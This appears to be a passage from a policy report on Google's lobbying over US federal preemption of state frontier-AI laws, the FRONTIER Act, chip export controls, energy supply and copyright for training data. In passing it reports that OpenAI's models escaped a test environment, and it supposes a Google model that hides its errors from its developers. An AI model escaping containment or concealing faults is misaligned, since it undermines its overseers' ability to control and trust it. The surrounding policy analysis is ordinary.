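| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 summary | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Probably somewhat more than in July |

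### Washington's attempts to override the states

The Senate rejected the first proposal on 1 July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, House Republicans tried and failed to attach a ban on state AI rules to the annual defence bill. Some of the opposition came from Republicans, including Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, who told Semafor's *Debatable* that she wanted a national standard as "a floor" and that states should be free to go further.

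President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some of a federal broadband programme's funding. A president can sue a state or withhold certain grants, but only Congress (or a court applying a federal law) can displace a state's statute. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, made this objection within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

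The administration got some results anyway. In Utah, Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which resembled SB 53 in its computing threshold, public safety plans and 15-day deadline for incident reports. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). In May, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Legislators in both states may have had other reasons. Utah's voters evidently didn't hold the bill against Fiefia, who beat a sitting senator in a primary in June.

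In its legislative framework of 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It wanted states to keep their general laws on fraud and on protecting consumers and children, and their say over where data centres are built. But it argued that states should not regulate AI development or penalise developers when a third party uses a model unlawfully (Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026)). Google had asked for a similar limit on developers' liability a year earlier.

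Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the document "hollow" in Common Dreams' *Trump AI Framework Would Deliver 'Big Tech's Top Policy Priority'*. He argued that preemption on these terms would leave the country with almost no AI regulation, because there were no national rules to replace the state ones. His claim is too sweeping, since the White House would have left states their general laws, but it is fair for frontier models, because the administration proposed no serious federal duty on their developers.

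### The June draft

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. States would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI systems but could still regulate how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety plan and let licensed auditors check every six months whether they were following it. A violation could cost them up to $1 million a day. Both the limits on states and the requirements for developers would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)).

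The draft would have affected more than the frontier laws. Trahan's office named two other Californian laws, one requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and one on watermarks for AI-generated content, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that the industry would use it to challenge state laws in court. The leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

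The sponsors split the draft into smaller bills. Its safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The proposal would require any company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, hire an independent auditor every year, publish a redacted version of the audit, and report catastrophic risks from models it uses only internally.

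Google would almost certainly qualify as a "very large" developer, meaning one with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI. It would have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a federally licensed body that could see its unredacted records at any time and would judge whether its safeguards were good enough. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one, and could renew the order only after a fresh finding. The developer could challenge the order in court.

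The Act is considerably stronger than the FARO that Google proposed in June, because it sets federal minimums for a company's framework and an IVO would judge the result. It would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, which Hassabis's plan for a standards body does not. The IVO could examine such a model, and the Secretary could stop its use.

The Act would also make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer improvise with export controls to address such a risk, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026, though it might still cite a different ground. Developers might value this limit as much as relief from state laws.

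One weakness is that an IVO would accept a developer's safeguards if the model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If a company expected a model to cure several common cancers, the model could meet this standard despite an alarming chance of disaster. Much would depend on who estimated the benefits, and the developer would know the model best. Each company would also choose its own IVO from the licensed ones. The sponsors evidently see the danger, because they would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the IVOs were independent of the industry.

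The July version of Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at, although the word "new" might suggest that laws already in force would survive. States would keep their laws on minors, their generally applicable laws and their rules for people who deploy or use AI. SB 53's requirements for frameworks, model reports and incident reports would all be at risk. Its protection for employees might survive because the clause doesn't list it, although a court could treat it as part of the same subject.

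### The shift to a floor

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary of the bill in which Section 9 became floor preemption, so state laws that protect people better than the Act would stand. She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

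Under a federal floor, someone has to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. Suppose a state law covered more types of incidents than the federal law, including break-ins like Gemini's, but gave developers 15 days to report them instead of three. A court could compare the laws as a whole and perhaps strike down the state law, the only rule that covered such break-ins. It could instead compare them duty by duty and keep the state's longer list with the federal deadline. The second approach fits the purpose of a floor better, but the bill would need to specify it.

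Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that nobody on a Washington panel on 1 December expected a quick result. Butler didn't expect a bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia, who plans to bring his Utah proposal back, was not confident either. The third panellist, Matt Schruers, runs CCIA, one of Google's trade associations. He expected some federal action but doubted that it would be comprehensive.

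### Where Google and its trade associations stand

Google does not appear to have taken a public position on either version of the FRONTIER Act. *What They're Saying*, published by Representative Lori Trahan's office in July, contains praise from nine organisations, but all nine are research or advocacy groups, so Google's absence is not evidence that it opposes the act. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that large AI developers as well as safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits, but he didn't name the developers.

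The table sets out what Google and two trade associations have said in their own names.

| Who | Measure | Position | Is it Google's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | State rules on frontier models, March 2025 | Asked Washington to override them | Yes |
| Google | Federal regulator for frontier models, June 2026 | Suggested one, with annual audits | Yes |
| CCIA | White House framework, March 2026 | Praised its "urgency"; warned against rules "not calibrated for risk" | Only the wish for a national standard |
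| CCIA | Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, May 2026 | Asked the governor for a veto; he signed it | Not shown |
| Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) | June 2026 draft | Praised it and asked for "preemptive" legislation | Not shown |

Google's 2025 request covers every state rule on frontier development, so there is no need to infer the company's general view from an association's letters. But the request is nearly two years old, and Google has since accepted the idea of binding federal duties. If it still wants uniform rules as much as it did then, it has more reason to prefer the July version of the Act to the November one, which would leave it subject to whatever the strictest state required. On the other hand, a federal floor would bind careless rivals across the country, which helps a company that already follows its own framework.

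CCIA's opinion of a federal floor, which would harmonise only the minimum requirements, isn't settled either. At the December panel, Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach.

Google has also taken part in less formal lobbying. In May 2026 a nonprofit arm of ITI flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings from executives of Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. Shaw (2026) notes in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that the June draft appeared four days after they returned. The timing is weak evidence of influence, because most of a 269-page draft must have been written before the trip. Shaw also reports that ITI and its members wanted voluntary safety standards, whereas the draft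 made audits compulsory. But the guests included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI, and campaigners for state laws would have struggled to get three days of their time.

One of the aides worked for Tom Emmer, one of the House Republican leaders whose campaign committees received $5,000 from Google's NetPAC in March 2025. That donation came 15 months before the draft, so it is very weak evidence of an attempt to influence the draft.

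Alphabet spent about $9.4 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in the first half of 2026, adding its two quarterly figures. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports the AI industry, started with $100 million from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a co-founder of OpenAI, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor. That is the largest sum anyone has linked to preemption. An affiliated group campaigns for a single national framework.

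### The case for one national rule

The White House's main argument is that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". A developer trains one model and offers it everywhere. It would be impractical to train a separate version for Illinois, so if Illinois required changes to the model itself, people in Texas would get the changed model without having a say in the law. National security is a further reason for federal control, because federal weapons scientists can test models with classified information that state officials usually can't see.

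This is a good argument against 50 different rules on how models must behave. The existing state laws mostly require developers to write things down, follow their own plans and report accidents. The argument is much weaker against these laws because, for example, filing a report in California doesn't change the chatbot that people in Texas use.

Duplication is a burden, but it seems a small one for frontier developers. If thieves copied a model's weights, the company would have to notify California within 15 days and New York within 72 hours. It could write one report and send it to both within 72 hours. Differing definitions are a bigger problem, and Schruers worries about them, but his best example comes from online safety laws, where one rule requires a company to check users' ages and another restricts the data it would need to do so. He also argues that inconsistent rules hurt small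 businesses most, but the frontier laws barely apply to small businesses.

CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. He counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Only a tiny fraction of these concern frontier models. The projected savings come mostly from offices and shops adopting AI faster, so they can't depend much on whether Google has to report stolen model weights to New York.

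Supporters of preemption also have an argument against delay. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption" (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026)). A plausible reason is that each new state law creates officials and campaigners with a reason to defend it.

The best argument for a national rule is that it could be stronger than the state laws it replaced. No state can suspend a model's development across the country, but Trahan and Obernolte's bill would let the federal government do so. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he wanted some flaws fixed. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, also supported the narrower July version,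 according to Capitol Releases. A strong federal law without the state laws would probably do more to address misuse and misalignment than the state laws alone.

### The case against displacing state laws first

The objection is mostly about timing. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that the FRONTIER Act would override state laws immediately, while the federal market in verifiers would "take years to set up". If the president signed the July version on 1 March 2027, states would lose their power that day. The Commerce Department would have 180 days, until late August, to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the rules for licensing IVOs. Agencies often miss such deadlines. Organisations would then have to apply for licences, hire people who understand frontier models and sign contracts with developers. In the meantime, a developer could release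 several new models without an IVO examining any of them.

The group also warned that courts might read the clause too broadly and apply it to state laws that protect patients and consumers. Its other concern was that preemption under the July version would have no end date, whereas the June draft limited it to three years. If a later administration declined to enforce the Act, states couldn't step back in. The bill offers some protection by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and seek penalties, but they would be enforcing federal rules that they couldn't improve.

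The history of these bills also supports the states' side, and it fits Fiefia's description of states as "laboratories of democracy" fairly well. Lawyers whom Hendrix cites say the June draft borrowed from the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the Senate had kept the ten-year moratorium in July 2025, those three laws might not exist, and Congress would have had no working examples to copy.

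The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing and supported the July bill, wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. Congress could do this duty by duty. California's deadline for incident reports would lapse once the new Under Secretary was accepting reports, and its rules on frameworks once the federal minimums were in force. In the meantime, Google would have a few extra filings to make. Supporters of preemption could reply that no federal law will ever pass if states keep all their current authority, because the industry would get nothing in exchange. That may be true of the Congress that sat in 2026, but it doesn't explain why preemption has to take effect on the first day.

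## Chip exports and energy

Congress has been slow to regulate frontier AI, but the executive branch can already restrict what American companies send abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration used that power to issue the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited where Google could build data centres and who could hold the weights of its best models. Google objected to the rule in the same March 2025 submission in which it requested more electricity. The rule made the two issues related by tying how much an American company could expand abroad to how much it expanded at home, where Google expected to run short of power.

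### How the Diffusion Rule worked

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Trump took office. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), a law firm's guide. The rule also sorted countries into three tiers, which determined how easily a buyer could get a licence or an exemption.

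| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates | Capped for each country |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under American arms embargoes, plus Macau | Effectively none |

The bureau capped each tier-two country at 790 million units of processing performance for 2025 to 2027. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025) equates this to roughly 50,000 advanced chips, so each chip counts for about 15,800 units. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington to protect the chips. A small buyer could import up to 26.9 million units a year, or about 1,700 chips, without a licence, and these did not count towards its country's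 cap.

Big cloud companies could avoid the country caps. A company headquartered in a tier-one country could apply for a special status that let it build data centres almost anywhere outside tier three. In return, it had to report to the bureau, meet security standards, and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, no more than a quarter outside tier one, and no more than 7% in any single tier-two country.

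An American cloud company with a million advanced chips would have to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States and could put up to 70,000 in India, more than India's whole ordinary allowance. To put 100,000 in India, it would need about 1.43 million chips in total, with at least 714,000 in the United States. It couldn't expand much in India without first finding the land and electricity for more data centres at home.

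The security standards were demanding. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists checks on owners, staff and suppliers, as well as FedRAMP High, a strict American standard for cloud services that handle sensitive government data.

The bureau also controlled the weights of AI models for the first time. The controls covered models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, the figure that California and Google later chose for their own definitions of a frontier model. Winter-Levy notes that no existing model had reached that figure in January 2025. Companies would need a licence to send such weights abroad, and the bureau would normally refuse if the recipient's headquarters were outside tier one. Tier-one companies could use an exemption only if they stored the weights in a secure facility. The bureau exempted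 open models and any closed model weaker than the best open one.

Finally, the bureau warned cloud providers about companies from outside tier one that rented computing power to train models above the threshold. A provider that didn't ask whether such a customer planned to take the model abroad could be helping to break the law. According to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, the bureau was trying to close a gap that let Chinese developers rent American computing power they weren't allowed to buy.

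### Which dangers the bureau had in mind

Misuse was the main risk described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule cited an American intelligence assessment that AI could help people without special training develop weapons of mass destruction, and that it could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It gave the example of a model trained on data about chemicals or biological sequences, which could provide laboratory instructions and troubleshooting to someone who wanted to make a weapon.

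Google DeepMind wants the whole field to protect its model weights. The bureau's controls would have directly required American developers to do so, but only for weights they stored abroad. Because open models were exempt, the protection would have been useful only while closed models were well ahead of open ones.

Limits on chip exports fit DeepMind's four areas less well. If a hostile army bought 50,000 chips and trained its own model to plan attacks, the army would be the model's developer and would intend the harm. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm against the developer's intent, so the four areas don't cover this case, just as they don't cover a developer that seizes power. Most governments would still worry about this danger, which is a good reason not to judge export policy by the four areas alone.

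The Diffusion Rule did better on the three tests for a policy request than anything Google asked for in March 2025. The bureau named misuse, and the rule would have reduced it somewhat. The rule also placed legal duties on chip exporters, cloud companies and the developers of the largest models.

### Was the burden disproportionate?

Google devoted two sentences of its submission to the Diffusion Rule. It supported the national-security goals but thought the rule might be counterproductive and imposed "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It gave no figures and no example of a burden.

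The 7% limit is the best candidate. A cloud company tends to build where its customers are, so a limit on each country could force it to turn customers away in a large market such as India. There was also a risk that they would go to Chinese suppliers, which the bureau couldn't limit. Just Security notes that Google wanted officials to consider how new rules would affect America's market share.

Oracle, another American cloud company, made a fuller case in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025). It complained that the government was regulating nearly all commercial cloud computing in the world without consulting anyone, and argued that cloud providers already monitor their chips closely because the chips earn them money. This is not very reassuring, since a provider can know that a chip is busy and that the customer has paid without knowing what the customer is training.

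There are several arguments on the other side. Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, says the security requirements for the big cloud companies are relatively straightforward. He explains that officials wanted to use American cloud providers as gatekeepers, which gives them an advantage over local competitors that must apply for chips under a national cap. He also reports the Biden administration's view that China could not export AI chips in large numbers, so tier-two countries had few alternatives. Microsoft, which competes with Google in cloud computing, said in January that it felt "confident" about the rule, according to SunStar's *Google urges for less stringent AI copyright rules*, but by April it was among the critics.

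Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic wanted tighter limits on tier two and controls that covered the weaker H20 chips Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Anthropic's position also suited its business, because it develops models but doesn't sell cloud computing, so it had much less to lose from limits on where data centres could go.

Google's objection seems reasonable as a criticism of the limits on individual countries, but it seems to describe the rule as a whole poorly. The longer analysis Google promised by 15 May could have settled this by showing which planned data centres the rule would have stopped.

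### What happened to the rule, and to Google's promised analysis

The Trump administration cancelled the Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before Google's deadline. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials gave reasons close to Google's, that the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, and a diplomatic one, that it downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The bureau's docket closed with 67 public comments. It is unclear whether Google's analysis was among them, and after 13 May the company had little reason to publish an analysis.

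As with the AI Action Plan, this doesn't show that Google persuaded anyone. Nvidia and Oracle had lobbied harder, and Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of the bureau, had expressed reservations about the rule at his confirmation hearing in February, before Google's submission. TechNet, one of Google's trade associations, made a milder request. Its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) asked the Commerce Department to review and improve the rule.

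The administration promised a replacement rule and issued guidance in the meantime. The table compares each part of the old rule with what Google suggested in March 2025 and what the government announced in May.

| Part of the rule | Danger | Google's suggestion | Announced on 13 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country tiers and caps | Smuggling; hostile states building their own systems | More money and better tools for enforcement; work with other governments | Advice on spotting smuggling; warning about Huawei's AI chips |
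| Limits on where cloud companies build | Critical computing power moving abroad | More energy and infrastructure at home | No equivalent |
| Questions for cloud customers | Chinese developers renting American chips | "Wider ecosystem issues beyond limits on hardware exports" | Warning about using American chips for Chinese models |
| Secure storage for weights | Theft, then misuse | Guidelines on security | No equivalent |

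Google therefore offered a partial substitute. Its ideas on enforcement were sensible, because a cap is useless if smugglers can get round it, and the bureau was short of money. The administration had just cut the bureau's budget for the year by 10.5%, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit Burdensome AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). But the bureau needs a rule to enforce, and Google didn't say which limits on chips it would accept. It offered guidelines on weights, which a careless developer could ignore.

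Simpler controls also have a drawback. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that after the United States extended controls to Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. If officials kept adding countries one at a time, smugglers would keep moving, and the government might eventually return to something like the three tiers.

That nearly happened in 2026. By March the bureau was drafting a new chip export rule with a tiered review, according to press reports cited by Fudan University (2026). The Commerce Department denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*). At the end of May the bureau clarified that its licence rules apply to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, according to *The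 U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026).

### Google as a chip maker

Google's interests in export policy are more complicated than those of most cloud companies because it designs its own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and rents them out through its cloud business. The Diffusion Rule's limits counted every sufficiently advanced chip a company owned, so Google couldn't have avoided them by using TPUs instead of Nvidia's chips.

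A company that rents out chips cares mainly about where it may build data centres, while a company that sells them, such as Nvidia, also cares about which customers may buy them. If Google sells more of its own chips for use in other companies' data centres, it will gain more from easy export licences, and its view of export controls will be less like that of a company that only needs secure data centres.

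In March 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose "full-stack" export packages that combine chips, data centres, models and software. Google is one of very few companies that make nearly everything such a package needs. CCIA, one of its trade associations, commented on the programme in December 2025 and cited Google's models and TensorFlow software as examples of its members' contribution to American innovation (CCIA (2025)). The comments show why the programme would suit Google, but they come from the association rather than from Google itself.

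In January 2026 the bureau made it easier to sell chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China, on conditions that include testing by an independent American laboratory before export, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Google does not appear to have requested or opposed this change, and its lobbying reports list bills on chip controls without giving its position on them.

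### Energy as the "core constraint"

Google supported its claim that power supply was the "core constraint" by citing growing demand for computing. It wrote that the computing power needed to train models had historically doubled every six months, or grown sixteenfold in two years. It expected the computing power needed to run them to grow by "orders of magnitude". It said more efficient chips and software would help but might not prevent a large rise in demand.

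The 40 gigawatts of extra demand that Google cited is about the output of 40 large nuclear reactors. The projection came from the research firm SemiAnalysis and was a year old when Google used it. It covered the whole world, so it doesn't show how much the American grid would have to supply.

Google asked for faster permits and new transmission lines, which would bring power from places that have plenty of it, such as windy plains, to places where companies want data centres. It also asked for stronger links between regional grids, which would let one region help another during a heatwave, and for incentives for utilities to get more out of what they already have. For example, sensors can show when a power line can safely carry more current, such as on a cold, windy day, and installing them is much quicker than building a second line.

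Google also asked for "federal and state tools for de-risking investments" in advanced power generation and grid technology. If a new type of reactor is planned at $5 billion and ends up costing $8 billion, the investors or their customers have to cover the extra $3 billion unless the public helps. Under a government guarantee, taxpayers might have to cover it instead. That can be a good bargain if engineers learn enough from the first reactor to build the next ten cheaply, but it moves the risk from companies to the public.

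In its submission, Google asks for protection for those who invest in energy but not for households, and it does not say who should pay for the grid upgrades that data centres need. If a utility spends $400 million on lines and substations for one data centre and spreads the cost over two million customers, each of them pays $200. The utility could instead charge the data centre, but if the data centre paid through its bills and closed after five years, the other customers would be left with the rest of the cost. A regulator could prevent this by making large customers pay upfront or commit to a minimum bill for many years.

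This is a political problem for Google as well as a question of fairness, because Washington can't solve it alone. Google wanted the federal government to override the states on frontier models, but it asked for "coordinated federal, state, local, and industry action" on energy, since states regulate most electricity bills and local officials often decide whether a data centre can go ahead. The White House's March 2026 framework for Congress left that arrangement in place. County officials who worry about bills, water or noise can still refuse a data centre, whatever Congress does about state AI laws.

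Alphabet's spending helps explain why energy came first in the submission. In July 2026 it raised its planned capital spending for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion, SiliconANGLE reported. By comparison, it spent $9.4 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in the first half of the year. The capital spending covers more than AI, but a company investing on that scale has good reason to worry about finished data centres without a power connection.

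None of Google's energy requests addresses a risk in Google DeepMind's paper, and more electricity could speed up the race between developers. If power really is the core constraint, the shortage has been slowing development, which has given the field some of the time that Hassabis says it lacks.

That argument has limits, because much of the new electricity would run existing models for ordinary users, which does little to speed up the next generation. Safety research needs computing power too. And if companies can't get enough electricity in the United States, some will build in countries with weaker security, which was one of the dangers the Diffusion Rule addressed. Winter-Levy thought the rule made sense only if Washington also reformed energy and permitting. Google similarly wrote that export controls work best alongside "domestic energy and infrastructure development". On this view,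 Google's energy requests would have supported the Diffusion Rule, even though Google opposed it.

### "Our lead is not assured"

Google justified both sets of requests with the same argument. It wrote that America leads the world in AI, but that "our lead is not assured" and "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Axios reported at the time that administration officials had made beating China a major priority, so the argument suited its audience. Google named China only in its passage on patents, where it warned that foreign owners of bad patents could block American companies.

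Others drew the opposite conclusion about the Diffusion Rule from the same premise. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (April 2025) called the rule "essential to winning strategic competition with China" and asked the government to keep and strengthen it. CNAS (2025), a security think tank, thought the rule carried risks but could help preserve the American lead, and warned that even a short pause in controls could let China stockpile chips. The free-market Cato Institute agreed that American leadership was "far from assured" and argued against the rule for that reason. It thought the United States would stay ahead by spreading its models around the world, because developers learn from how people everywhere use them.

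The disagreement over caps on chip exports is about where the US lead in AI comes from. Caps protect the lead if it comes from having far more computing power than China, but damage it if it comes from having the most customers. Saying that the lead is at risk doesn't help anyone choose between these views. Google was closer to the second, which also suits its business of selling cloud services.

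A lead over China could improve safety by giving American developers time to fix problems. Suppose they are 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, and Google discovers that its newest model hides its errors from its developers. Google could spend six months fixing the problem and still be six months ahead of China. But its closest competitors are American, and if one of them is only two months behind, it would overtake Google before the fix was finished. American companies could use the full lead for safety only by slowing down together, and Google's submission contained nothing like the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis later proposed.

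Another answer is influence, as in the case of the Emirati technology company G42. To get Nvidia chips, G42 negotiated for months, then sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and worked with Microsoft under new security rules, according to Winter-Levy. Washington got these concessions because G42 couldn't easily get the chips elsewhere and Washington was willing to withhold them. The Diffusion Rule would have made such deals standard procedure, with security commitments and a promise not to use the chips to violate human rights. Google said it wanted the world to adopt American standards, but it opposed the strongest tool the government had for getting other countries to accept them. It preferred shared technical standards and mutual recognition of tests, which are more pleasant for allies but give reluctant countries less reason to agree.

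The race to the bottom that Shah and colleagues warn about counts against this. "Our lead is not assured" is true whether the lead is two months or five years, so it is always a reason to go faster. A Chinese company can make the same case to its own government about catching up, and each side can then cite the other's spending as evidence. Google's submission does not describe a lead large enough to give up some of it for safety.

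Shah and colleagues also worry about careless developers getting ahead of cautious ones, so the paper doesn't settle the matter against Google. Someone who believes Chinese developers would be more careless than American ones can accept everything in the paper and still want America to stay ahead. But that person should also want to keep the most advanced chips out of China, strict security for model weights, and a plan for using the lead. Google asked for better enforcement against smuggling, which would help keep the chips out of China. It asked only for guidelines on securing weights, and it offered no plan for using the lead.

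## Copyright and access to training data

Training a model requires an enormous amount of text and images, much of it protected by copyright. Google wants to train on openly available web content without paying for it. It has asked American, British and European officials for laws that allow this, and its requests vary with each jurisdiction's existing laws.

### One newspaper, three legal systems

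Suppose a local newspaper has 300,000 old articles free to read on its website and another 100,000 behind a paywall. A developer uses a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves them, to copy the free articles, then trains a model to predict the next word in them and in billions of other pages. The trained model can discuss the town's history, but the developer had to copy the articles to train it, and copyright law restricts copying.

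In the United States, the developer would rely on fair use, a doctrine that excuses some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. The developer could argue that a model is very different from a newspaper and that news is mostly factual. The newspaper could reply that the developer is a business, copied whole articles and will take its readers. The answer is uncertain until a court decides. The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune are among the newspapers that have sued OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Associated Press' *Thomson Reuters scores early win in AI copyright battles in the US* (2025).

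The European Union has a text-and-data-mining exception, which lets people copy works so that software can look for patterns in them. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive covers commercial developers, but copyright owners can opt out. A newspaper could opt out by adding a line to robots.txt, a file on its website that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. A developer would then need a licence to copy its articles.

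Britain's copyright exception covers only non-commercial research by people who already have lawful access to the work, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A university with lawful access to a newspaper's archive could study it for such research, but a company training a commercial model in Britain would need the newspaper's permission.

### What Google asked for in the United States

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Google wrote that fair use and data-mining exceptions allow AI training "without significantly impacting rightsholders". Google gave no evidence for this, but its general position had some independent support. In comments titled *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, the copyright scholar Sag (2025) urged the government to affirm fair use for training and argued that an "international equilibrium" on such exceptions had emerged.

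Walker (2026), in *Google at the Global Forum on Intellectual Property*, a speech in Singapore, later defended the claim by comparing a model to students who read novels in a public library, learn how plot twists work and go home to write their own. He said that requiring a licence for every piece of public data "would end AI innovation". He wanted copyright law to deal with outputs instead, so that users who get a model to reproduce a protected story would be infringing, just as if they had typed it out themselves.

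Google made a similar request on privacy. Besides the exemption for public information, it wanted a federal law to treat public and anonymous data differently from data that identifies a person. But public data can also identify people. A marathon result, a court record and a caption under a school photograph are all public, and a stalker could combine them to work out where somebody lives. Google also asked for a national approach to privacy, to avoid differences between states, and asked the government to encourage technologies that protect personal data.

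Google's patent request has little to do with data, although Google put it under the same heading. It concerns inter partes review, the procedure for challenging patents granted by mistake. Google wanted the Patent Office to stop using its discretion to turn down good requests for review, and to keep enough staff to hear them. It cited a 2013 study which found that the office's error rate may be nearly 40% for software. Any company that develops AI could reasonably worry about this, and Google has a particular interest in the system because it owns the largest portfolio of AI patents, as Walker said in Singapore.

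### What it asked for in Britain and the European Union

The British government consulted on copyright and AI from December 2024 to February 2025. It preferred a copyright exception for any purpose, with an opt-out for rights holders and some duties on developers to be open about their data (option 3). In its response, Google (2025) called a broad exception without an opt-out (option 2) the most competitive choice but accepted option 3 with changes, asking for weaker transparency duties and an additional exception for commercial research. Google was more accommodating than OpenAI, which, according to Press Gazette, asked for option 2.

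Google wrote that "training on the open web must be free" and that an owner's right to refuse "does not extend to a right to be paid". Under this position, a local newspaper could keep its articles out of Google's models, but Google would not have to offer payment for them.

Google mostly wants EU copyright law left unchanged. The European Commission is reviewing the 2019 directive, and Google's *Contribution to the Commission’s Call for Evidence on a Targeted Initiative* (2026) asked the Commission to keep Article 4 and not to add reporting duties or arbitration over payment. Google thought it premature to change the rules before the EU's AI Office began enforcing the existing ones in August 2026. It also suggested some new measures, such as public registers of who owns which rights, and policies against crawlers that ignore opt-outs or pretend to be Google's.

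| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial training on public web pages | Depends on fair use | Needs a licence | Allowed unless the owner opts out |
| Google's main request | Protect fair use | New exception with an opt-out, plus one for commercial research | Keep the existing exception |
| Opt-out | Voluntary, through Google's own tools | Accepted as part of a new law | Already in law |
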